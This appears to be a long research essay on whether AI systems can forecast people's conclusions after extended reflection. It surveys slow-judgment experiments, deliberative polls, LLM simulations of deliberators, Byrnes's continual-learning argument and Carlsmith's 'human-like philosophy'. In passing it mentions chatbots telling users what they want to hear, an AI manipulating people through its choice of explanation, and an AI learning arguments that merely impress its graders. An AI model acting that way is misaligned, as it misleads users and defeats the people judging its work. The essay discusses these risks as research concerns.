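It may be easier to predict how many people would reach a view than what any one of them would conclude. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree on something, even if it can't predict individuals. Predicting the share works best if people reflect separately. If 1,000 people each have an independent 50% chance of adopting Ann's rule, the share who do will usually be within about three percentage points of 50%. If they talk until they all agree, the share will be either 0% or 100%, and predicting which could be as hard as predicting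 a single person's conclusion.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability *spread*, and thinks an AI should be more cautious when spread is greater. His proposed rules would let a fairly weak consensus prevent something but require a much stronger one to impose a particular future. If the spread is too large, the AI should leave the matter open or shut down safely instead of guessing.

The question "What would these people conclude after a century of reflection?" has no definite answer until someone chooses a procedure. The procedure must specify what the people read and in what order, whom they talk to, whether they can reopen old conclusions, and what happens if they stop listening. Two forecasters that assume different procedures could give opposite answers about the same people and both be right.

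## Evidence on predicting judgments after longer thought

In several experiments, researchers set a procedure, gave people time to think or talk, and recorded how their judgments changed. The time ranged from seconds to a long weekend. In a few cases, the researchers asked the same people again months later.

### The Predicting Slow Judgments project

The most direct attempt to predict judgments after longer thought is a 2018 project by Evans and colleagues at the University of Oxford and Ought, a research organisation that worked on using machine learning for deliberation. They hoped a model could learn from many quick judgments and a few slow ones. They collected 18,577 judgments on 2,379 estimation puzzles, which they called Fermi questions, and 7,974 on 1,769 political statements from the fact-checking site Politifact. People could search the web when judging the statements but not when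 solving the puzzles.

Each model had to predict the final probability a person gave after up to about four minutes on a puzzle or eight on a statement. The researchers trained each model twice, once with all the slow judgments in the training set and once with only 3% of them, and kept the quick judgments both times. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better.

| Method | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, 3% of them | Politifact, all slow labels | Politifact, 3% of them |
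|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Linear regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |

Matrix factorization is a standard way to predict someone's film ratings from those of similar people. With 3% of the slow labels, matrix factorization and the regression kept 60% to 77% of their advantage over always predicting 50%. Quick judgments therefore seem a useful substitute for slow ones, but the results don't show how much they contributed, because they include no model trained without quick judgments.

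Predicting a person's judgment is different from predicting the truth. A "clairvoyant" model that always gave the correct answer with full confidence had an error of 0.216 on the puzzles and 0.242 on the statements, much worse than always predicting 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong. When the researchers adjusted it to predict people's average judgment of true claims for each true claim, and their average judgment of false claims for each false one, its error fell to about 0.11 on both. A model that knows more facts can therefore predict people better, provided it also learns how far their judgments differ from the facts. On moral questions, it would have no known correct answers to start from.

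Evans and colleagues reported serious problems with their dataset. The slow judgments were more accurate than the quick ones, but by less than they had hoped. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, which made it hard to tell real differences between people from noise. There were also too few questions for the models of the time to learn anything from the wording. The regression did well although it ignored the wording and who was answering. The researchers recommended using tasks where extra research would help more, and collecting far more data per person. They had also tried a third task, rating machine-learning papers, but volunteers supplied too little data. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* page now lists the data-collection app as discontinued.

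A current language model could read the questions, which would help with the wording problem. But the project did not test extrapolation, because the training data always included some slow judgments. The public data could support a small test, in which a model is trained only on judgments made within the first 75 seconds of a puzzle and predicts those made by 255 seconds, 3.4 times as long.

The project's pilot study shows more clearly how judgments changed with time. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans reports that the researchers recruited 250 people for each task and gave them up to 320 seconds per puzzle and 540 per statement. Accuracy rose from 59% for the quickest judgments to 79% for the slowest on the puzzles, and from 56% to 65% on the statements. But the average squared error on the statements tended to rise, because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy.

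The share of people who crossed from one side of 50% to the other was 12% in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth. The decline may reflect opinions settling, but most people used much less than the time allowed, so some judgments may have stopped changing only because people had stopped working on the question. A model trained on these records would learn when volunteers lose interest as well as what they conclude after more thought.

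### What a few seconds change

In 2023 Flanagan and colleagues tested whether a short delay changes how people apply rules. For example, a rule might ban shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean. Someone in brand-new shoes breaks the letter of the rule but not its purpose, while someone with filthy bare feet obeys the letter but defeats the purpose. Some participants had to answer within 4 seconds, and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

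*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reports that breaking the letter of a rule raised the share of people who called it a violation by about 48 percentage points under time pressure and 66 after a delay. Breaking the rule's purpose raised that share by about 39 points under time pressure and 24 after the delay. The delayed group, which had eleven more seconds, therefore gave considerably more weight to the letter of the rule, but they also had to write a short justification, which may account for part of the shift.

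One explanation is that the delay lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction. If so, most of the change might happen in a single step, and waiting an hour would add little. Extrapolating linearly from the results at 4 and 15 seconds would then give badly wrong predictions of later judgments.

Nunes and colleagues also tested whether language models show the same shift. They told eight models either to answer within 4 seconds or to reflect for 15, although the models' computing time was the same in both conditions. Two of the four newer models shifted as people do. The other two gave more weight to purpose when told to reflect, the opposite of the human pattern.

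The researchers then ran five reasoning models at low, medium or high reasoning effort. Most showed no detectable change. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of breaking the letter of a rule fell from 79 points at low effort to 69 at high, whereas in people it rose with time. Letting a model think for longer is therefore not a reliable way to predict what a person would say after longer thought.

### A weekend of deliberation, and afterwards

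The best records of longer thought come from *deliberative polls*. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give the participants balanced briefing material, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. They then repeat the survey, and a control group answers the same questions without deliberating.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed 523 American voters who met in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, and a control group of 844. The average views of Republican and Democratic participants moved closer together on 20 of 26 proposals that had sharply divided the parties. Some shifts were as large as 40 percentage points, while the control group's views hardly changed.

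Ten months later, the participants had returned much of the way to their original views, and the remaining change could no longer be distinguished from the control group's. Yet the weekend still seemed to affect how they meant to vote. A year after it, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among the participants and by 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to greater political engagement.

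Opinions lasted better in a later poll on election reform, which had more than 500 participants. The table shows support at each survey, as reported in the follow-up to *America in One Room*, a series of polls that the organisation Helena runs with Stanford.

| Position | Before | After deliberation | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights on release from prison | 50% | 65% | 58% |
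| Oppose letting parties challenge voters and counts | 49% | 72% | 59% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |

On three of the four proposals, about half of the change remained. These figures probably overstate how well opinions lasted in general, because the follow-up gives results only for proposals where the change persisted relative to the control group. Siu also found that some changes persisted among more than 400 young voters who deliberated in July 2024.

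Follow-up surveys measure what remains of a weekend's deliberation after participants return to their usual news and friends, not the effect of deliberating for longer. Fishkin and colleagues argue that people's considered judgment is the one they give at the end of the weekend, when the arguments are fresh. Someone could reasonably prefer the views people still hold after ten months of ordinary life.

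Group averages also don't show how individuals change. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants in three large deliberative polls changed places relative to one another instead of simply shifting together. Some individual changes are noise, which no forecaster could be expected to predict. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that when people answered the same survey questions twice, ten days apart, their two answers fell on opposite sides of the midpoint 8.1% of the time.

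### From ten minutes to a weekend

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) indirectly tests whether a short process points in the same direction as a longer one. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six language models about a policy topic or, in the control group, travel. The policy conversations averaged ten minutes and covered 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls.

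People's views moved by about one point on a ten-point scale. Across the proposals, the average shifts were positively associated with those in the original polls (p = 0.02 for questions on American politics and 0.01 for questions on AI). The control group showed no association. So the shifts after ten minutes of conversation gave some indication of how a much longer deliberation had changed other people's views.

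But the conversations did not narrow disagreement as the original polls had. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was essentially unchanged after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than a room of political opponents would. A forecast based on the short conversations could therefore get the average right but still mispredict whether people would come to agree. The chats and polls also differ in procedure as well as length, so comparing them isn't a clean test of extrapolation.

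### Language models that simulate the deliberators

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) also tried to simulate a deliberative poll, with language models in place of the people. The original poll, held in South Korea in 2017, was on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, the researchers created 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents, including their age, sex, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six.

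Among the real participants who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after they had received information and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. The agents started between 29% and 89%, depending on the model, and ended between 31% and 49%. All six models therefore ended with a majority against resuming, the opposite of the real result. Telling the agents how their real counterparts had first answered raised the final figures to between 43% and 54%, mostly because the agents kept the side they were given.

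Assuming no change in opinion would have produced an error of only 2.2 points, far smaller than that of any simulation. That forecast is hard to beat on this poll because average opinion barely moved. The simulated debate was also much simpler than the real event, which had moderators and expert presentations. Still, any model that predicts views after deliberation should have to beat the assumption of no change.

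Agents in the debate changed their minds almost as they would have alone. When each agent saw only its own earlier statements, final support differed from the debate result by at most 9 points. A transcript can therefore look like a good discussion even if the discussion had little effect on the outcome.

When the researchers asked the models directly, all six gave the real panel's recommendation, which was to resume construction. A correct direct prediction could therefore have come from training data, and would not have shown that a model can predict the result of a deliberation. A fair test needs a deliberation that finished after the model's training data ended.

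Other studies predict how people's answers change over years of ordinary life. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) used an American panel that surveyed the same people in 1986, 1989, 1994, 2001, 2011 and 2019. Given someone's earlier answers, the best of 35 open-weight models predicted their 2019 answers with 65% accuracy. The researchers estimate that gaining another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much training compute, and that accuracy would level off at about 77% if current trends continued. None of the models tested was a frontier reasoning model, so current systems may do considerably better.

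Even if we treat the 25 years of earlier answers as the training horizon, predicting the 2019 answers requires extrapolating by a factor of only 1.3. The answers also cover health, money and other parts of people's lives, which change for many reasons besides thinking. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) similarly predicts Dutch households' later answers from their earlier ones. None of these studies trains a model on the results of short deliberations and tests it on the results of much longer ones.

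### Years of thought in the training text

Developers may not need to run long deliberations, because people have already written down the results of many. A research paper may come from a year's work on one problem, and a philosopher's last book may draw on forty years of thought. Language models train on huge amounts of such text. If some ways of thinking appear only after months on a question, the text may contain examples of them, in which case the model would not have to extrapolate from people's first ten minutes of thought.

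This is a good reason not to equate a model's training horizon with the length of the longest timed experiment. The table compares some records with a century, or 880,000 hours, assuming 20 hours of discussion in a deliberative weekend and 2,000 hours in a working year.

| Record | Hours of thought | A century is longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest judgments in the 2018 project | 0.13 | 6.6 million |
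| Conversation with a chatbot | 0.17 | 5.3 million |
| Deliberative weekend | 20 | 44,000 |
| Year of research on one problem | 2,000 | 440 |
| Forty-year career | 80,000 | 11 |

A factor of 11 looks far more manageable than one of several million, but a published work is a poor endpoint label. It gives the conclusion and a tidy argument for it, and usually omits most of the thinking that led there, including the ideas the author tried and abandoned. It rarely includes what the author believed at the start or how long they spent. Evans and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for existing data. Reviews of academic papers, for instance, came with no earlier quick judgment by the same reviewer and no record of whether the reviewer had spent ten minutes or two hours.

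Published work is also a biased sample. People who think about a question for ten years and remain confused often publish nothing, so a model could learn that long thought ends in a clear thesis more often than it does. Discarding questions that don't settle in time creates a similar bias. And authors choose their own questions, so their conclusions are weak evidence of what a randomly chosen person would think after the same amount of work.

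Notebooks, letters and drafts record some of the missing path, including abandoned ideas, and successive books by one author provide a dated record of that person's views over decades. A developer could train a model on the early work of many authors and the later work of only some of them, then test whether it predicts the later views of the rest. To test extrapolation, the training examples would have to stop after, say, ten years, and the test would cover views at twenty and forty years. The model must not have been trained on the later books or anything about them, which rules out most models trained on ordinary web text.

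Historical records cover even longer periods, including more than three centuries of argument over Dai's question from 1690 about liberal democracy. A model trained only on text from before 1700 could try to predict what people thought in 1750, 1800 and 1900. But those people also lived through revolutions, wars and new inventions, and each generation replaced the last. Their views show how opinion changed in one particular history, and may be quite different from what the people of 1690 would have concluded if they had been able to keep thinking.

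## Imitating a thinker who learns while thinking

In reflection, unlike in long addition, the thinker picks up new concepts and then thinks with them. Someone who learns statistics in the third year of reflection will weigh evidence differently in the fourth.

Let x(t) be the person's views at hour t, and let w(t) be everything that determines how they think, including their concepts, skills and habits. Leaving aside what they read and hear,

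x(t+1) = F(x(t), w(t))

w(t+1) = U(w(t), x(t)).

F is an hour of thinking, and U is how that hour changes the thinker. Together they may still form a fixed step map, since how brains learn probably changes much less than what they have learned. But written records show a person's views and very little of w.

U is also hard to detect in short records. Suppose each hour of thought replaces 0.01% of a person's concepts and habits. About 2% will have changed after a week, 58% after a year, and practically all after a century. A model that treats the thinker as fixed would fit the first week almost perfectly.

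### Byrnes's argument

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability. Their developers freeze the weights after training, so a model begins each conversation with no memory of the last one unless other software supplies it.

In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that a model with frozen weights can't imitate a long learning process. The essay prompted the debate about serial depth mentioned earlier. In its main example, developers train a transformer to imitate a program as it learns the video game Breakout. The program starts with random weights and improves over a million steps of trial and error. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes doubts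 that it would keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played far better than anything in its training data.

The argument is that the transformer's weights are frozen, so whatever it learns while playing has to fit into its prompt or its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it reads. Its serial depth within one pass is also fixed. But the program it imitates updates its own weights millions of times, and each change builds on the ones before. The transformer would have to simulate an entire, different learning algorithm while its own weights stay fixed.

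Training can't fix this, because it only finds the best imitation a transformer can compute. An ideal learner that considered every possible program would find the Breakout program's learning algorithm, but it would need unlimited computing power. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to know what a large learning algorithm does after millions of updates is to carry out the updates. This is close to Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, though Byrnes offers it as a practical judgment rather than a theorem.

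Byrnes applies the same reasoning to a large group of geniuses sealed in a data centre with a virtual world to live in. After a hundred years, they would have new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Byrnes thinks language models with fixed weights could not do the same, but might one day imitate the group for a minute. People rarely form a new concept in a minute, so imitating them for that long takes almost no learning. A model could therefore do well on every test with short deliberations and still lack the ability to learn, which matters most over a century.

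In the comments, Byrnes adds a thought experiment. Developers train a language model on text from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that builds on it, then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because the books explain each concept in terms of others. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is. A student can spend weeks on the books while her brain changes, but the model has to make sense of them from scratch every time it writes a token.

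Byrnes expects someone to invent a system that learns continually, using code that changes the system's weights as it runs. He does not claim that language models are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence.

### Replies

One commenter accepted that a single pass has limited depth but replied that written notes remove the limit. A model that has worked out what a matrix is can write an explanation, and the first layers of the next pass can use it. Byrnes answered that such notes only add to the textbooks, which already contain good explanations, and that the model still has just one pass to understand the relevant part before it writes the next token. If the student could send her notes back to herself before the course, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the subject.

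The same commenter thought that stored activations could replace changed weights. A transformer keeps some of the numbers it computed for earlier tokens and uses them at every later one, so a good internal representation of "matrix" could stay available. Byrnes pointed out that results from deep layers still reach the early layers only through written tokens. A network that fed its last layer back into its first would avoid this, and Byrnes granted that one with a large enough memory could in principle imitate another network's changing weights. But Byrnes doubted that training would ever produce such a solution, or that anyone could afford to run it.

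Several commenters hope that reinforcement learning can teach a model to learn during a long task. A model that does so earns more reward, so training on longer tasks should favour the ability. This training might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, try several, and notice when one hasn't worked. The process could be very inefficient, but so was the human discovery of linear algebra. Byrnes thinks that reinforcement learning can't produce this ability either.

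Another commenter noted that models already navigate unfamiliar code on eight-hour tasks, which ten years ago might have seemed to require learning. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks by recombining what they knew. One could say the same of agents that finish a week's work, so success on such tasks can't settle the dispute. The linear algebra experiment could settle it, because its designers would know which concepts the model had never seen.

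If frozen weights are the problem, developers could also update them, either by regularly training a model on its own best work or by using a second network to turn new documents into small changes to its weights, as researchers at Sakana AI did in February 2026. Byrnes does not think Sakana's method is real continual learning. A model that kept retraining itself would qualify, but Byrnes would no longer call it an imitator. Byrnes also doubts that a closed group of language models could get useful new concepts into their own weights this way.

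This reply seems the most promising for forecasting reflection, where the name matters less than whether the system changes as the person would. In a separate exchange, a critic of Byrnes suggested using imitation to find the learning rule. Developers would define a family of learning algorithms and search for the one that best reproduces a person's behaviour. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle. The model would then learn U instead of a fixed w, but it would need records long enough to show U's effect. A small error in U would also produce a slightly different thinker, who would then learn different things. The critic agreed that imitating someone faithfully for 1,000 years may be hard, partly because nobody has lived that long and it isn't clear what the right answer would be.

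### Can a model with fixed weights outgrow its teacher?

In *in-context reinforcement learning*, a model with fixed weights is supposed to get better at a task by reading the record of its own attempts. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues trained transformers to do this using the histories of programs that were learning tasks, and reported that the transformers then improved at similar new tasks.

Byrnes objects that such a model may have copied the teacher's discoveries without learning how to make any. If your friend takes an hour to find an enemy's weak point in a video game, you can watch and then win in five minutes without getting better at finding weak points. Byrnes therefore proposes ending the recordings while the teacher is still improving and checking whether the student goes on to beat the best play it has seen, which is a held-out-length test of learning itself.

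Byrnes had found no paper with a positive result. A commenter thought a graph in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* showed one, because the student scored far above its teacher, but later withdrew the claim. The graph covered only the teacher's first 31 attempts, and the student had probably learned from many later ones. The commenter also mentioned OmniRL, which trained on randomly generated tasks and could then learn quite different ones with fixed weights, though it did no better than a good conventional learning program.

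A third commenter reported a small success with longer runs. A recurrent network learned to imitate a standard strategy for choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. It was trained on runs of 50 choices and kept learning usefully up to the hundredth choice, twice the training length. But a player of this game only needs to remember how often they have tried each machine and what it paid. They don't need to form new concepts, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a network could imitate a thinker who does.

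Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. One way to run it is to train a model only on text from before the subject existed and then give it the textbooks. If that model failed, the cause might be that so little text survives from the period. Removing linear algebra from modern text would leave more to train on, but developers would also have to remove much of physics, statistics and computing. Testing an ordinary model on a theory published after its training data ended would be easier, but most new theories rely heavily on old concepts.

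### New concepts in the proofs of 2026

Byrnes also cited mathematicians, who seemed to agree in early 2026 that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. That view was still common in May, when *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the systems were mostly reusing techniques from the literature. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) sorted the results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

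By then Claude had already produced an apparent exception, a proof of a result related to the distribution of prime numbers. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed a real new idea, which the proof seemed to supply.

The evidence grew in October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 21% of the results as counterexamples. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros in a wide region where nobody had been able to rule them out. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

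Some of the papers build on one another. The one on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. So AI systems can build on results that were in no system's training data. This is a weaker ability than building on new concepts, because a mathematician can use a theorem without understanding its proof but can't use eigenvectors without understanding matrices.

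In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which specifies where the zeta function's important zeros lie. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages.

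A Lean proof this long is evidence against the view that language models fail whenever new material becomes deep and interconnected, since each part has to follow from earlier parts. It doesn't show whether Claude formed new concepts. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that AI proofs have given people no insight, but the code could contain ideas that nobody has recognized yet. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari looks forward to learning more as mathematicians come to understand the proof together. If they find definitions in it that help with other problems, Byrnes's position will look much weaker.

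Even that would not show that a model could imitate a century of moral thought. Lean rejects every invalid step, so a system can build on its own work without accumulating errors. Byrnes remarked about an earlier AI system that relied on Lean that people did mathematics long before they had proof checkers. A person reflecting on how to live has no checker either, and a model imitating them would have to work without one.

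### Extending concepts as people would

A forecaster might not need to reproduce every change in a thinker if it could extend the thinker's concepts in the right way. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes much of philosophy as extending concepts. He compares people's firm judgments about familiar cases to training data. Philosophers seek a reflective equilibrium that also covers strange cases. AI systems will face many situations that human concepts don't settle, and people will want them to extend those concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection.

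Carlsmith calls this philosophy "human-like" rather than "correct" because some questions may have no correct answer. For example, different ways of extending our moral practice might give different verdicts on whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, and perhaps none of them is objectively right. People could still care a great deal that the practice was extended in their own way, even if they couldn't describe that way. Teaching an AI to do this would resemble raising it in a culture more than teaching it mathematics.

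An AI needs both the capability and the disposition to do such philosophy. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, since a superintelligence would know how people extend their concepts. He worries more about whether it would choose to extend them that way. Byrnes's argument and the lack of long records are both reasons to doubt that advanced AIs will have the capability by default. An AI could be far better than people at philosophy in general and still not know where a particular group's thinking would lead.

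Asking people, often the obvious solution, doesn't always work. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Suppose an AI has to determine whether some way of influencing people would count as manipulating them. It may predict that they will say yes if it explains the case one way and no if it explains it another. Its choice of explanation could then itself be manipulative, so it has to extend the concept without their help.

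Carlsmith doesn't think anyone needs to forecast the end of reflection now. People have always had to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path, and AIs that follow instructions and don't turn against people could help with those steps. Working a few steps at a time requires much less extrapolation. An AI that extends a concept to next year's cases can get corrections then, unless the decision is irreversible.

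Carlsmith suggests training AIs on good examples of people applying their principles to new cases, and letting AIs reflect in a contained setting to see where they end up. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay was less hopeful, arguing that human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and that a powerful AI might learn to produce arguments that merely impress its graders. The commenter added that because philosophical traditions disagree, developers would have to impose one of them on everybody or somehow reproduce them all, and found neither option acceptable.

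### Reasoning well without imitating anyone

An AI could also try to find the right answers without asking what people would conclude. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that people seem to know many things that nobody can check, for example that stars still exist after they pass out of sight. Evolution did not select people for philosophical knowledge, so perhaps a general ability to reason is enough to acquire it.

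In the first of the essay's two detailed plans, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This requires graders to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Readers of a great philosopher plausibly can, but that might stop being true at some level. Like a chain of forecasts, the plan also passes on any mistake that every grader shares. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

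The second plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the best performers about ethics. This uses the available evidence well, but going from checkable questions to ethics is also an extrapolation. Climate models that did about equally well on the recorded climate disagreed about a warmer one. Bentham's Bulldog likewise accepts that good reasoning may not reach the right moral view if it starts from the wrong intuitions.

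Bentham's Bulldog suggests that ethics would be easier for AIs if moral facts depended on what people would value under ideal conditions, because people can verify what they would value in other circumstances. They may be able to verify what they would value after an afternoon with better information, but not after a century of reflection, because nobody can carry out that test.

Reasoning well and imitating people can give very different forecasts. In the 2018 study of slow judgments, a model that always gave the correct answer was worse at predicting people's answers than one that always gave 50%. Conversely, a perfect imitation of someone's reflection would include all their mistakes.

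The two approaches agree when any careful thinker would reach the same conclusion. A mathematician who could study the Riemann hypothesis for a century would presumably end up accepting it, and we can predict this now without simulating any of the mathematician's thought. In such cases good reasoning is enough to predict the endpoint, whether or not a model could imitate the concepts the mathematician would have formed on the way.

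The question about pigs probably has parts of both kinds. Careful thinkers should converge on how much pain an experiment causes and whether another method would work as well. How much a pig's pain should count against a patient's life may depend on who is thinking and what they have learned by then. An AI could settle the factual parts by its own reasoning, but to forecast a particular group's verdict, it would have to predict how those people would change.
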